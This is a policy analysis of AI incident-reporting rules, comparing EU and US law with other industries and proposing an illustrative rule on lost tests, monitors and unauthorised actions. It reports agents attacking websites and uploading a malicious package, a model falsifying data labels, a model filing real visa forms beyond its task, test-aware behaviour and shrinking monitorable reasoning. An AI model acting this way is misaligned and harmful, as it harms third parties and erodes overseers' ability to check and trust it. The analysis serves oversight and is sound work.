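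The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The code's five-day reporting duty requires only a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood", not confirmation, but the suspected breach must also be serious. If the agents tried to exploit the flaw and failed, the event was a near miss that OpenAI had no duty to report within five days, and the AI Office had to learn of it from outsiders.

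Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Even the Hugging Face case is contested, because the breach happened during a test. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

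A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 partly supports him by requiring providers to assess risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The code also applies incident reporting to a model's whole lifecycle. But a provider could argue that a duty to assess risks during development does not make every testing accident reportable. The dispute matters most for unreleased models, such as the more capable of the two that attacked Hugging Face.

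### Guidance and criticism

The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. The Commission said one aim of the reporting duty was to "detect risks early", which fits poorly with a definition of serious incidents that requires harm. The draft covers only Article 73, a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. The law firm Freshfields points out that it does not address reports under Article 55.

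act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a reporting template that the Commission has issued for providers of general-purpose models. The template helps a company that has decided to report, but the threshold for reporting remains unsettled. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, says that many terms in Article 3(49) are undefined or vague and that industry has widely criticised them for causing confusion. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the code also leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives providers some leeway. Companies have reason to want clearer terms, but the RubyGems case suggests that vagueness can also help a company that prefers not to report.

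Critics outside industry have focused on accountability and enforcement. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament warn that the EU left gaps when it shelved its plans for AI liability rules. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab says it is unclear who would be responsible if a provider sold a model that then hacked a website. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules. These rules would give victims a way to seek compensation but could also discourage reporting.

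Brando Benifei, one of the four and a lead negotiator of the Act, also considers the AI Office, which employs about 125 people, badly understaffed. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter supported having 200 staff to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. They complained that urgent deadlines left nobody at the Office assigned to follow frontier developments. Because of US export controls, it also took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, so the Office cannot count on quickly replacing a provider's failed tests with its own.

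The same experts asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers to reach the AI Office. This would be particularly useful for Measure 7.6, because the provider's own staff will usually be the first to know that a safety test was invalid.

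## AI developers that can no longer test or monitor a model as before

AI developers have begun to lose some of their ability to assess their models. In 2026, models exceeded the range that some tests could measure, some test results could no longer be trusted, and some monitoring of models in use became weaker. Outsiders know about these problems mostly because developers chose to publish them.

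### Tests that run out of range

The testing organisation METR estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a model that could manage 20-hour tasks might be hard to tell from one that could manage 200-hour tasks. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for models that could handle 40-hour tasks, this test could not show whether a new model needed them.

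A near-perfect score on a safety test means the model handles the attacks in that test well, but it leaves almost no room to show whether the next model is safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model in September, reports a 99.99% success rate in tests of whether the model keeps to higher-priority instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI also dropped two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models were already scoring near the maximum.

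Developers can often tell in advance that a model will reach a test's maximum score, because its scores approach the maximum first. Replacing the test may take much longer. For instance, calibrating a 100-hour task requires finding skilled people willing to spend 100 hours on it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because the test still produces a score. OpenAI measured it using 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Two models then continued each task from the same point in a simulated workspace. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was 0.76% when several earlier models did the original tasks as real work.

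Some of the evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol came from the same simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, while Sol received 73. If Astra behaved well because it suspected a test, that difference would overstate the improvement. OpenAI therefore excluded cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also had another model try to identify the real continuation in pairs of real and simulated ones. That model wrongly picked Astra's simulated continuation 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

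Both checks are useful, but the first catches only suspicions that the model writes down. Anthropic's researchers have looked for unwritten suspicions with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts, they found signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test but didn't mention it in its reasoning, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Counting written remarks may therefore miss many of a model's suspicions.

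Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra in six environments designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high setting for reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests. Given the short period and how often Astra mentioned being evaluated, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

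Models do not always behave better when they believe they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it worked to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic said the environment offered clear evidence that the model was on the real internet. A model that wrongly thinks nothing is real may act carelessly in deployment, so a developer cannot correct for test awareness simply by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than the test result.

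OpenAI compares results affected by such reasoning to those from a test whose questions the model saw in training. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, it added a note to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health evaluation, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The HealthBench error may have had little bearing on severe risks, but OpenAI announced both changes in the same change log at the top of a web page, where a regulator would have had to notice them.

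### Why developers read a model's reasoning

If a test cannot show how a model will behave, a developer can monitor the model as it works. For example, a second AI model can read the first model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts, and flag signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well the second model can detect misbehaviour from that text.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. First, a model may need to write its reasoning down to do hard tasks. Nearly all frontier models use the transformer design, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text the model produces. A longer sequence of steps has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. Second, models often reason in writing even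 on easier tasks that don't require it. Monitoring that relies on this habit is less dependable because the habit can change without making the model less capable.

Both conditions are fragile, according to Korbak and colleagues. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding only correct answers, which does not require the reasoning to stay in readable English. If developers reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to leave out information a monitor needs. Rewarding only the final answer for looking good can have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the answer and the reasoning. Researchers are also developing models that carry out long sequences of steps internally, without producing any text.

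*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models under training pressure learned to obscure their reasoning in some experiments, while in others it stayed legible. Even a legible chain of thought has limits. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when a task does not require written reasoning.

Still, developers would lose a valuable safeguard if they could no longer monitor a model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the July attack on Hugging Face.

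### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's monitorability had decreased. The statement was one of seven points in its *Safety overview* (2026).

The finding came from tests that OpenAI had introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. The main score multiplies the share of true cases the monitor detects by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. OpenAI ran the tests with monitors that could read only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything.

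Monitors given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and monitors given everything generally did worse too. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but remained in a few tests. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that the length of the tasks it could complete this way might have grown about tenfold. Astra was also much better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. It complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape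 it for a monitor, though this ability does not prove that the model hides anything.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its alignment tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits. This is a reasonable argument, since a weaker monitor matters less if there is less misbehaviour to catch. However, the alignment tests are less trustworthy when the model recognises them more often. OpenAI measured that recognition mostly by reading the chain of thought, which had also become less informative, so checks that should have compensated for one another had all weakened in the same model.

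OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It gave no figure for the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the next model is to it. A US nuclear plant, by contrast, has to know in advance which combination of failed instruments it must report by telephone.

Other developers have reported similar difficulties. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although the model's reasoning remained legible. Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models. In October, OpenAI published a report on misaligned activity by its agents, with "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume OpenAI added these because readers would have struggled with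 the original.

None of these losses meets the three US state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The EU's code of practice may require a developer to update its report on a model if such a loss undermines the model's safety case, depending on what that case relied on.

### Training that graded the reasoning by accident

Developers can also make a model harder to monitor by mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good attempts. Developers who want an honest chain of thought try to hide it from the grader, so that training doesn't reward the model for writing reasoning that the grader scores highly. Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that they had mistakenly let graders see the chain of thought.

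| Models | Share of training affected | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | System card, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | Risk update, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts | Blog post, after April's disclosure by Anthropic |

The figures for Anthropic come from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Redwood also describes an earlier case in which graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent it. The technical error that exposed the reasoning in 8% of episodes went unnoticed through the training of several models. Anthropic disclosed the error more than five weeks after it released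 Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think the errors posed significant risks at the model's level of ability, but wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood notes that Anthropic's safety argument did not rely much on reading the chain of thought. The mistake was therefore less serious than it would have been for a developer whose argument depended on reading it.

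Redwood estimated that a few hours' work could have revealed the larger error. If 8% of all episodes were faulty, someone who inspected exactly what the grader saw in 100 random episodes would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing every faulty one. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. These estimates assume that the inspector knew what to look for, and Redwood admitted that it was speculating about how the error arose.

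OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a model's reasoning is graded during training, ran it on past training, and found that it had done this by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence that OpenAI then published. Letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Redwood mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had.

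The training could still have suppressed rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the attempts in which the grader could see its reasoning, and the grader penalized it each time. This would affect only 15 in every million training attempts. (Redwood's post gives 150, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, which would barely change its overall monitorability score. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

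An outsider would need to know the total amount of training to judge how much harm a small share of faulty grading could do. OpenAI keeps that figure secret for commercial reasons, and Redwood called it the most important fact missing from the post. A developer could much more easily give such a figure to a regulator in confidence than publish it.

GPT-5.4 Thinking's system card, dated 5 March 2026, was the first from any developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much access to the chain of thought improved monitoring. The published scores did not reveal that graders had mistakenly been shown some of the model's reasoning during training. Outsiders learned this at least a month later. A score describes how a model performed on a set of tests, so readers cannot tell from it whether something went wrong in training.

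### What researchers and companies have proposed

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Their paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the idea already had support inside the companies that would have to act on it.

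In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a "monitorability tax", the cost to a developer of keeping its models' reasoning readable. If a rival can build an equally capable model more cheaply without readable reasoning, a developer that keeps reasoning readable may lose business. They consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements to prevent this, and ways to verify compliance. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that developers publish test results and that governments prepare ways to verify compliance.

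*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* concentrates on new designs that do not use a chain of thought. Losing the chain of thought entirely is the most complete form of loss, but Astra still writes one, and the accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI did not involve a new design. A policy aimed only at model design could miss both problems.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommended four norms for developers in its *Issue Brief* (2026): publish monitorability tests, avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", prefer designs that need written reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. The second and third norms apply only "all else equal", and once standard tests exist, developers need to report results only "as appropriate". A company could therefore release a much less monitorable model, decide that publishing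 the results was inappropriate, and still claim to follow the norms.

Davies and Guest were more specific in the first version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which they presented in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They proposed four indicators, along with access to the chain of thought for outside experts:

- naturalness, or whether a person can follow the reasoning
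- faithfulness, or whether the text reflects how the model actually reached its answer
- detection, or how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- uplift, or how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone

In November, Davies and Bearman updated the paper to add outside access as a fifth indicator, along with details of the model's design. They wanted to cover models that still write a chain of thought but do more of their reasoning elsewhere. Developers would report the indicators every quarter or with each new model.

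Davies and Bearman also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already disclose. All three fully reported uplift and partly reported the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. Their results support a weaker conclusion, since no developer fully reported any indicator except uplift.

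Davies and Bearman chose their indicators from 21 candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on five criteria. One candidate was a report of real incidents in which misbehaviour got past a monitor. They call this the most direct evidence of failure and note precedents in aviation and nuclear power, but expect developers to resist releasing it. The incident report scored 18 out of 25. They instead chose detection rates in tests, which scored 19 because the methods for measuring them are more mature. The two candidates scored the same on the other four criteria.

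| Proposal | What a developer would do | When | Duty to notify a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak and colleagues | Publish test results, methods and limitations | Periodically, once credible tests exist | No |
| Delaney and colleagues | Publish test results; possibly follow agreements or laws that preserve readable reasoning | In system cards | Not in the advice to developers, though a law could add one |
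| Frontier Model Forum | Publish results "as appropriate" | Once standard tests exist | No |
| Davies and Bearman | Report five indicators and give qualified outsiders access | Every quarter or with each model | No, though outsiders with access might notice a loss |

All four would encourage developers to publish scores routinely, but none would by itself require a developer to tell a regulator, within a fixed time, that it had lost the ability to monitor a model or had found an error in training. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have made a stricter proposal, which Davies and Bearman summarise. It would require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that it can monitor the model as well as before. It would not cover a loss of monitorability in a model that still reasons in writing.

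### Whether a loss of monitorability can be reported

Critics of a reporting duty could point out that monitorability has no agreed measure. Developers define legibility and faithfulness differently, and a single developer's results can be hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra scored as more monitorable than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, because Astra was worse at hiding a violation, though it tried just as hard. Some other differences came from the monitor's mistakes. Korbak and colleagues also found it unclear how much monitorability is enough.

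Without a common measure, it is hard to compare companies, but a regulator can still learn of a loss at one of them. OpenAI compared two of its own models on the same tests and called the decrease "substantial". Each nuclear plant likewise adapts its reporting thresholds to its own equipment. If developers choose their own measures, however, they could pick a flattering test or train a model to do well on it. Davies and Bearman try to limit this by asking for several indicators, because a model that improved on one while getting worse on another would look suspicious.

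A gradual loss is harder to handle. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during training, so there was no single moment when an assessment tool stopped working. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour in one model and three percentage points less in each successor. A rule that required a report after a five-point drop from one model to the next would never apply, although the monitor would catch only 75% by the fifth successor. Comparing every model with the first would reveal the decline at the second successor. This requires the developer to keep the old test, but developers retire tests as models outgrow them.

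A duty to report could also make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both worry that if the public could read chains of thought, companies would train them to look harmless. This is a good argument against publishing the raw text, but a weaker one against requiring a confidential notice that monitoring has weakened. Even with confidential notices, a company that expected a penalty for every alarming result might be tempted to train for better ones. Korbak and colleagues also think that supervising a model's reasoning directly might improve its behaviour enough to justify a small decrease in monitorability, so a report should not in itself count as an admission of fault.

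A reporting duty limited to accidental grading would also miss some causes. Redwood suspects that other parts of training may affect the chain of thought more, such as training a new model on the outputs of an older one whose reasoning was already unreliable. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on one kind of mistake.

The most serious objection is that a developer that never measured monitorability has no loss to report, just as a nuclear operator that never rechecks its safety analysis has no error to report. OpenAI knew about the faulty grading because it built a system to search for it, and about Astra because it ran the same tests on two models. Its openness about Astra led to critical press coverage and questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen. A competitor could avoid such attention by not measuring monitorability, unless developers also had a duty to measure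 it.

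## How the rules compare, and what one for AI developers could say

A duty to measure matters because a company can report a harmless event only if somebody notices it. The table compares the older industries' rules with those for AI.

| Rule | Kind of trigger | Threshold | Clock | Recipient and protection | Known weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear, lost ability to assess an emergency | Functional loss | No method of doing the job remains | 8 hours | NRC, which publishes the notice | Hides the gradual loss of backups |
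| US nuclear, unanalysed condition | Defect in the analysis | Significantly degrades safety | 8 hours by telephone, 60 days in writing | NRC | Nothing is due until somebody finds the error |
| US aviation, serious incidents | Fixed list | Set in each entry, such as more than half the displays blank | Immediately | NTSB, which does not regulate airlines | Misses false readings and some near misses at low height |
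| EU aviation, occurrences | Fixed list | Set in the list | 72 hours for staff, then 72 for their organisation | National authority; no punishment for honest errors | Staff cannot be sure in advance that they are protected |
| EU offshore, critical equipment | Functional loss | Needs immediate remedial action | 10 working days | National authority | The operator judges what is urgent |
| US offshore, blowout preventers | Departure from specification | Any | 30 days | Regulator and a confidential statistics scheme | The regulator may not see individual reports |
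| British dangerous occurrences | Fixed list | Set in each entry, such as a 500 kg escape | Quickest practicable means, then 10 days | Safety authorities | Most entries need a collapse, fire or escape |
| US medical devices | "If it recurred" | Likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | FDA; a report is not necessarily an admission | The manufacturer judges the likelihood |
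| US state AI laws | Mostly harm | Deception is the only no-harm category | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | State offices; exempt from public records requests | A break-in without injury or deception may go unreported |
| EU AI code, incidents | Mostly harm | Listed outcomes | 2 to 15 days | AI Office; a report is not an admission | Providers mostly just track near misses |
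| EU AI code, Model Report updates | Defect in the analysis | Case for accepting the risk materially undermined | 5 business days after the provider approves the update | AI Office | No fixed limit on the time before approval |

Most of these rules set a reporting deadline that runs from when somebody discovers the event, and several accept a short first report. They differ most in who decides whether the event matters. Some rules list events that staff can observe directly. An engineer can check a blowout preventer against its specification, and a pilot can count blank screens. Other rules leave the company to judge whether a malfunction would be "likely" to injure someone, and the company usually has an interest in the answer. Boeing stayed silent about its missing alert after making a judgement of this sort. Lists reduce the need for such judgements, but they leave out whatever their drafters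 did not foresee. A rule for AI therefore needs triggers that staff can observe and a regulator with the power to add more.

The deadlines differ because the agencies use the reports differently. The NRC wants a call within eight hours so that it can consider compensatory measures while the capability is still lost. The FDA mostly looks for patterns across many devices, so 30 days is usually soon enough.

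### What nine industries suggest

Wei and Heim made the most systematic attempt to draw lessons for AI from older reporting schemes. They reviewed schemes in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified each scheme by its aim, who sends and receives reports, what kind of incident it covers, how close the event came to harm, whether the law requires reports, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards.

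Wei and Heim's framework distinguishes an "incident", which caused harm or could have, from an "issue", a flaw that exists before anything happens, such as a broken monitor. Some nuclear and aviation schemes appear to accept reports of both, but Wei and Heim warn that only outside experts may be able to find some AI issues, so those experts may need their own reporting channel.

US car makers had to hand over documents about safety defects, but the requirements did not make clear which documents counted. This vagueness allowed manufacturers to deny that defects existed or that the defects concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

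Sending reports to too many agencies can also weaken a scheme. In the US, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. AI developers could face a similar problem, since California and the EU already require reports, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. The longer version of Wei and Heim's paper describes one remedy, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports on matters from railway accidents to suspicious ships and passes each to the right agency.

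Fear of liability commonly keeps people from reporting incidents. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though what they would actually do may differ.

The study can suggest options but cannot show which ones make an industry safer, because Wei and Heim chose industries with robust reporting and so had few failed schemes to compare. The main exception is the railway scheme modelled on aviation's, which some companies joined and then left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim also doubt that the aviation model would transfer to AI, where competition discourages sharing and there are almost no unions to help run a scheme.

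### Proposals that cover near misses

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes tying the duty to report to the developer's own safety argument. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims with evidence that the system does not pose unacceptable risks. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim. For example, a developer that had claimed its system could not meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure would have to report finding the system guiding someone through an attack on an electricity substation, even if the attack failed.

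Ortega contrasts this test with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. The staff on call might not know enough about water plants, for instance, to judge what is plausible, but they could more easily compare an event with a written claim. One version of Ortega's test covers events that weaken the evidence for a claim, so it would also cover many losses of assessment capability, such as when a model recognises a safety test.

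The proposal gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, as Ortega acknowledges. As a remedy, the government would review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims would bring back the vagueness the test was meant to remove, because staff would again have to judge what is unacceptable. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face.

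The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that one has occurred. The events include attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, credible attempts to steal model weights, and the emergence of some dangerous capabilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* dates the bill to 25 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach began.

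The bill's explicit near-miss clause requires a developer to report if one of the listed events was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, and only something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as the conduct of a third party or "other fortuity". Events that the safeguards stopped do not count under the clause, which keeps the number of reports down. But this means a developer would have no duty under the clause to report a serious precursor in which three safeguards failed and the fourth worked. The bill does not list failed monitors or invalid tests either, although the Secretary could add events by regulation.

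Other federal drafts differ on reporting deadlines. According to a forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, the proposed FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, while the draft Great American AI Act would allow 15 days. The lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in *United States* in late November 2026 that the federal proposals had not become law.

Supporters of reporting also disagree about whether near misses belong in a mandatory scheme. Sidhu and colleagues cite CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, as arguing for mandatory reports of every incident, including near misses. A supporter of a federal incident database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require reports only of high-consequence events and leave near misses to voluntary reporting. Voluntary reporting is cheaper, but the railway experience suggests that many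 companies would not take part.

The need for a wider trigger is clearer than it was in July. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, officials in California have said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. GovAI says the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

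The executive branch has started designing its own disclosure process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts a case that Anthropic itself disclosed in October. A model in a test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. After the disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way to do so.

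### Whether such reporting reduces accidents

The studies that Wei and Heim cite come close to this question but do not answer it. Kesari's work is on data breaches, where researchers can compare complaints under different rules because identity theft is common and state laws differ. But a state that tightens its reporting law may take other measures against fraud at the same time, and a data breach is not a harmless event.

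Wei and Heim also cite a 1999 paper by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke for the claim that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events. That supports preventing near misses, but it doesn't show that a legal duty to report them would reduce them. The number of reports is also a poor measure of success, because it rises when staff become more honest and falls when they become either safer or more afraid. A good study would need a count of near misses that does not depend on reports, such as one based on the radar tracks near Reagan airport.

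Research on what share of events gets reported is more encouraging. According to one estimate in Wei and Heim's longer paper, the Federal Aviation Administration's systems received reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. A scheme can evidently capture most events of a well-defined kind, though this figure does not measure how many accidents the reports prevented.

Directly testing whether a reporting duty reduces severe accidents is close to impossible. Suppose a duty cuts the accident rate by a third. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to observe about 116 accidents before the duty began and about 78 in an equally long period afterwards. In an industry with one accident every 20 years, the first 116 would take more than 2,300 years to occur.

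Measuring whether a reporting law reduces accidents would be harder still in AI, because there are few frontier developers and a law would normally cover them all from the same day, leaving no comparison group. Researchers could still measure intermediate results, such as whether developers repair monitors faster or repeat each other's mistakes less often. Improvements would make it more plausible that the law reduces accidents, but would not prove it.

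### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. It combines parts of existing rules from several industries and would apply to "large" frontier developers, as the US state laws define them.

1. **Register.** Before it releases a model or lets its staff use the model widely, a developer gives the regulator a list of the tests and monitors on which its safety case depends. For each, it states the lowest acceptable performance, how often it will run the test, and any substitute. The regulator may add items or raise a minimum.
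2. **Lost test or monitor.** The developer reports if a listed monitor stops working, or falls below its minimum, for more than one hour without a working substitute. For a test, the limit is 72 hours, or the next decision that depends on the test if that comes sooner. A test that the developer fails to run on schedule counts as lost. The developer must also report any loss that exceeds 72 hours despite a substitute, and losses of one item that total more than 87 hours in a year. A substitute counts only if the developer listed it in advance and it reaches the same minimum.
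3. **Invalid result.** The developer reports if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a result does not support a release or training decision that relied on it. A written challenge from outside counts as reasonable grounds if the developer has not rebutted it within 30 days.
4. **Action outside authority.** The developer reports if a model acts, or tries to act, outside its written authorisation on a real system, unless the system belongs to the user who set the task. Harm, success and deception make no difference. The developer must also tell the system's owner.
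5. **Notice and report.** A first notice is due within 24 hours of discovering a lost test, a lost monitor or an unauthorised action, and within 72 hours of discovering an invalid result. The developer counts as knowing what any employee knows. It sends updates every four weeks and a full report within 60 days.
6. **Protection and penalty.** The regulator keeps reports confidential. It may not fine a developer for an event on the basis of a timely report, but it may order temporary safeguards and may use evidence that it obtains independently. It can fine a developer for each day that a report is late.
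7. **Answer.** Within 30 days of a full report, the regulator tells the developer what it will do and warns others that may have the same problem.

The first notice needs only a few lines on what happened, when, whether it is continuing, and what the developer is doing about it. The full report should cover the chain of events and the root cause, two items that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes from a draft of the EU code. It should also list the decisions affected and any similar earlier events. The developer could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, an option Sidhu and colleagues mention.

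The numbers come from existing practice, though some fit AI better than others.

| Number in the draft | Where it comes from | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour without a monitor | Nuclear warning sirens | Loosely. An agent can do much in an hour, but a shorter limit would catch routine restarts |
| 72 hours for a test, or for a loss with a substitute | Nuclear emergency centres | Fairly well |
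| 87 hours in a year | Older NRC guidance that such equipment should be out for no more than 1% of the year | Well. It stops a developer from splitting one long loss into several short ones |
| 24 hours for a lost monitor or unauthorised action | The limit for telling the US National Institutes of Health that an organism has escaped containment, according to Ortega; also the state AI laws' emergency limit | Well for unauthorised actions. For lost monitors it is slower than the NRC's 8 hours, because an AI regulator may have no night staff |
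| 72 hours for an invalid result | New York's AI law and EU aviation | Well. Staff need time to check the result |
| 30 days to rebut a challenge | US medical devices and blowout preventers | Loosely. Those are deadlines for reports |
| Updates every 4 weeks, full report in 60 days | The EU code for updates; the NRC for the full report | Well |
| 30 days for the regulator's answer | The time the AI Incident Reporting Act gives the Secretary of Commerce to inform Congress of certain reports | Loosely |

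### The draft applied to four invented events

**A six-hour monitoring outage.** A developer's coding agents run 10,000 sessions an hour, and an automatic monitor checks all of them. A software update breaks the monitor for six hours. Twelve employees take over, each reading 40 sessions an hour. By the end they have read 2,880 of the outage's 60,000 sessions, or 4.8%.

Human review was in place, but it was not a working substitute because it could not catch nearly as much misbehaviour as the monitor's minimum required. The developer must therefore send a notice. If it had cut traffic to 480 sessions an hour, its staff could have read every session. It would then not have had to report, provided it had listed this plan in advance and shown that its staff caught at least as much misbehaviour as the minimum required. The six hours would still have counted towards the yearly total.

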